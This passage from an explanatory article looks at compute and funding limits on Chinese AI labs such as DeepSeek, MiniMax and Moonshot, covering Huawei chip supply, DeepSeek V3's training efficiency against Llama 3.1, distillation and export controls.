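Huawei's deliveries will show which limit matters more. Liang expected Huawei to start supplying DeepSeek with training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. If the chips arrive in large numbers and DeepSeek still doesn't train a much larger model, money or strategy would be a more likely reason than a lack of chips.

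Money is already a serious limit for other labs. MiniMax had roughly $3.3 billion after its summer fundraising, which wouldn't quite pay for 6,250 servers even at the American price, and the company also has losses to cover. Logan Wright's argument that money will matter more than chips therefore fits MiniMax much better than DeepSeek.

### What cheaper training has saved

Chinese labs have found ways to train good models with far fewer chips. The clearest published example is still DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Meta used about 30.8 million to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight American model that V3 matched or beat on many tests.

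Most of the saving came from using only part of the model for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. The two models learned from similar amounts of text, so the rule of thumb for training gives:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens in training | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
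| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

V3 needed about one-eleventh as many operations as Llama, which is consistent with the difference in chip time. The $5.6 million excludes salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, so the full cost of developing V3 was higher. Llama wasn't an especially economical model, so the comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, but the saving on the final run was still large.

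Some improvements need hardly any chips. Liang said that research on chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, depends more on ideas than on hardware. This supports the view that Chinese labs can do well with small budgets.

### Whether cheaper training closes the gap

An efficiency gain narrows the gap only while competitors can't copy it. Suppose an American lab has 12 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, which is the national lead Goujon and Reynolds expect the US to have in 2027 if it strictly enforces its export controls. If the Chinese lab finds a way to get twice as much from each chip, the effective lead falls to six times. Once the American lab adopts the same method, the lead returns to 12 times, though both labs have better models.

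American labs can copy Chinese methods easily, because DeepSeek and others publish their weights and much of their research. Meta's Llama 4, released just over three months after DeepSeek's V3, also used only part of the model for each token. Meta had probably started work on it before V3 came out, which suggests that the idea wasn't exclusively Chinese. The leading American labs publish much less about how they train their models. Chinese labs can train their own models on the American models' answers, a method called distillation, but only after an American lab has finished the better model, and American companies are trying to stop the practice.

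Cheaper training can still help a lab that is behind. If each doubling of computing power improves models less than the last, the same 12-fold lead will matter less over time. Many customers also want a model that is good enough for a particular job. Once Chinese labs can train one cheaply, a stronger American model won't necessarily win those customers back.

How far Chinese models trail depends on the measure. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In July, Liang estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the computing power. Both can be right, because a small difference in score may take a long time to close, and DeepSeek may not have had China's best model. Liang's figure is only one executive's judgement, but it was unflattering to DeepSeek.

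The estimate also implies very fast progress. If quality depended only on computing power and method, a lab with a twentieth of the computing power would have to make up that 20-fold difference to match today's American models. Doing so in 12 to 18 months would require halving the remaining difference every three to four months. Better methods alone are unlikely to achieve that, so DeepSeek must also have been counting on more chips, learning from stronger models, or both.

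Both estimates predate the November rule. Moonshot has since warned that losing overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. At one release a year, its newest model would be six months old on average, up from three, so Moonshot would fall about three months further behind even if each new model were as good as planned.
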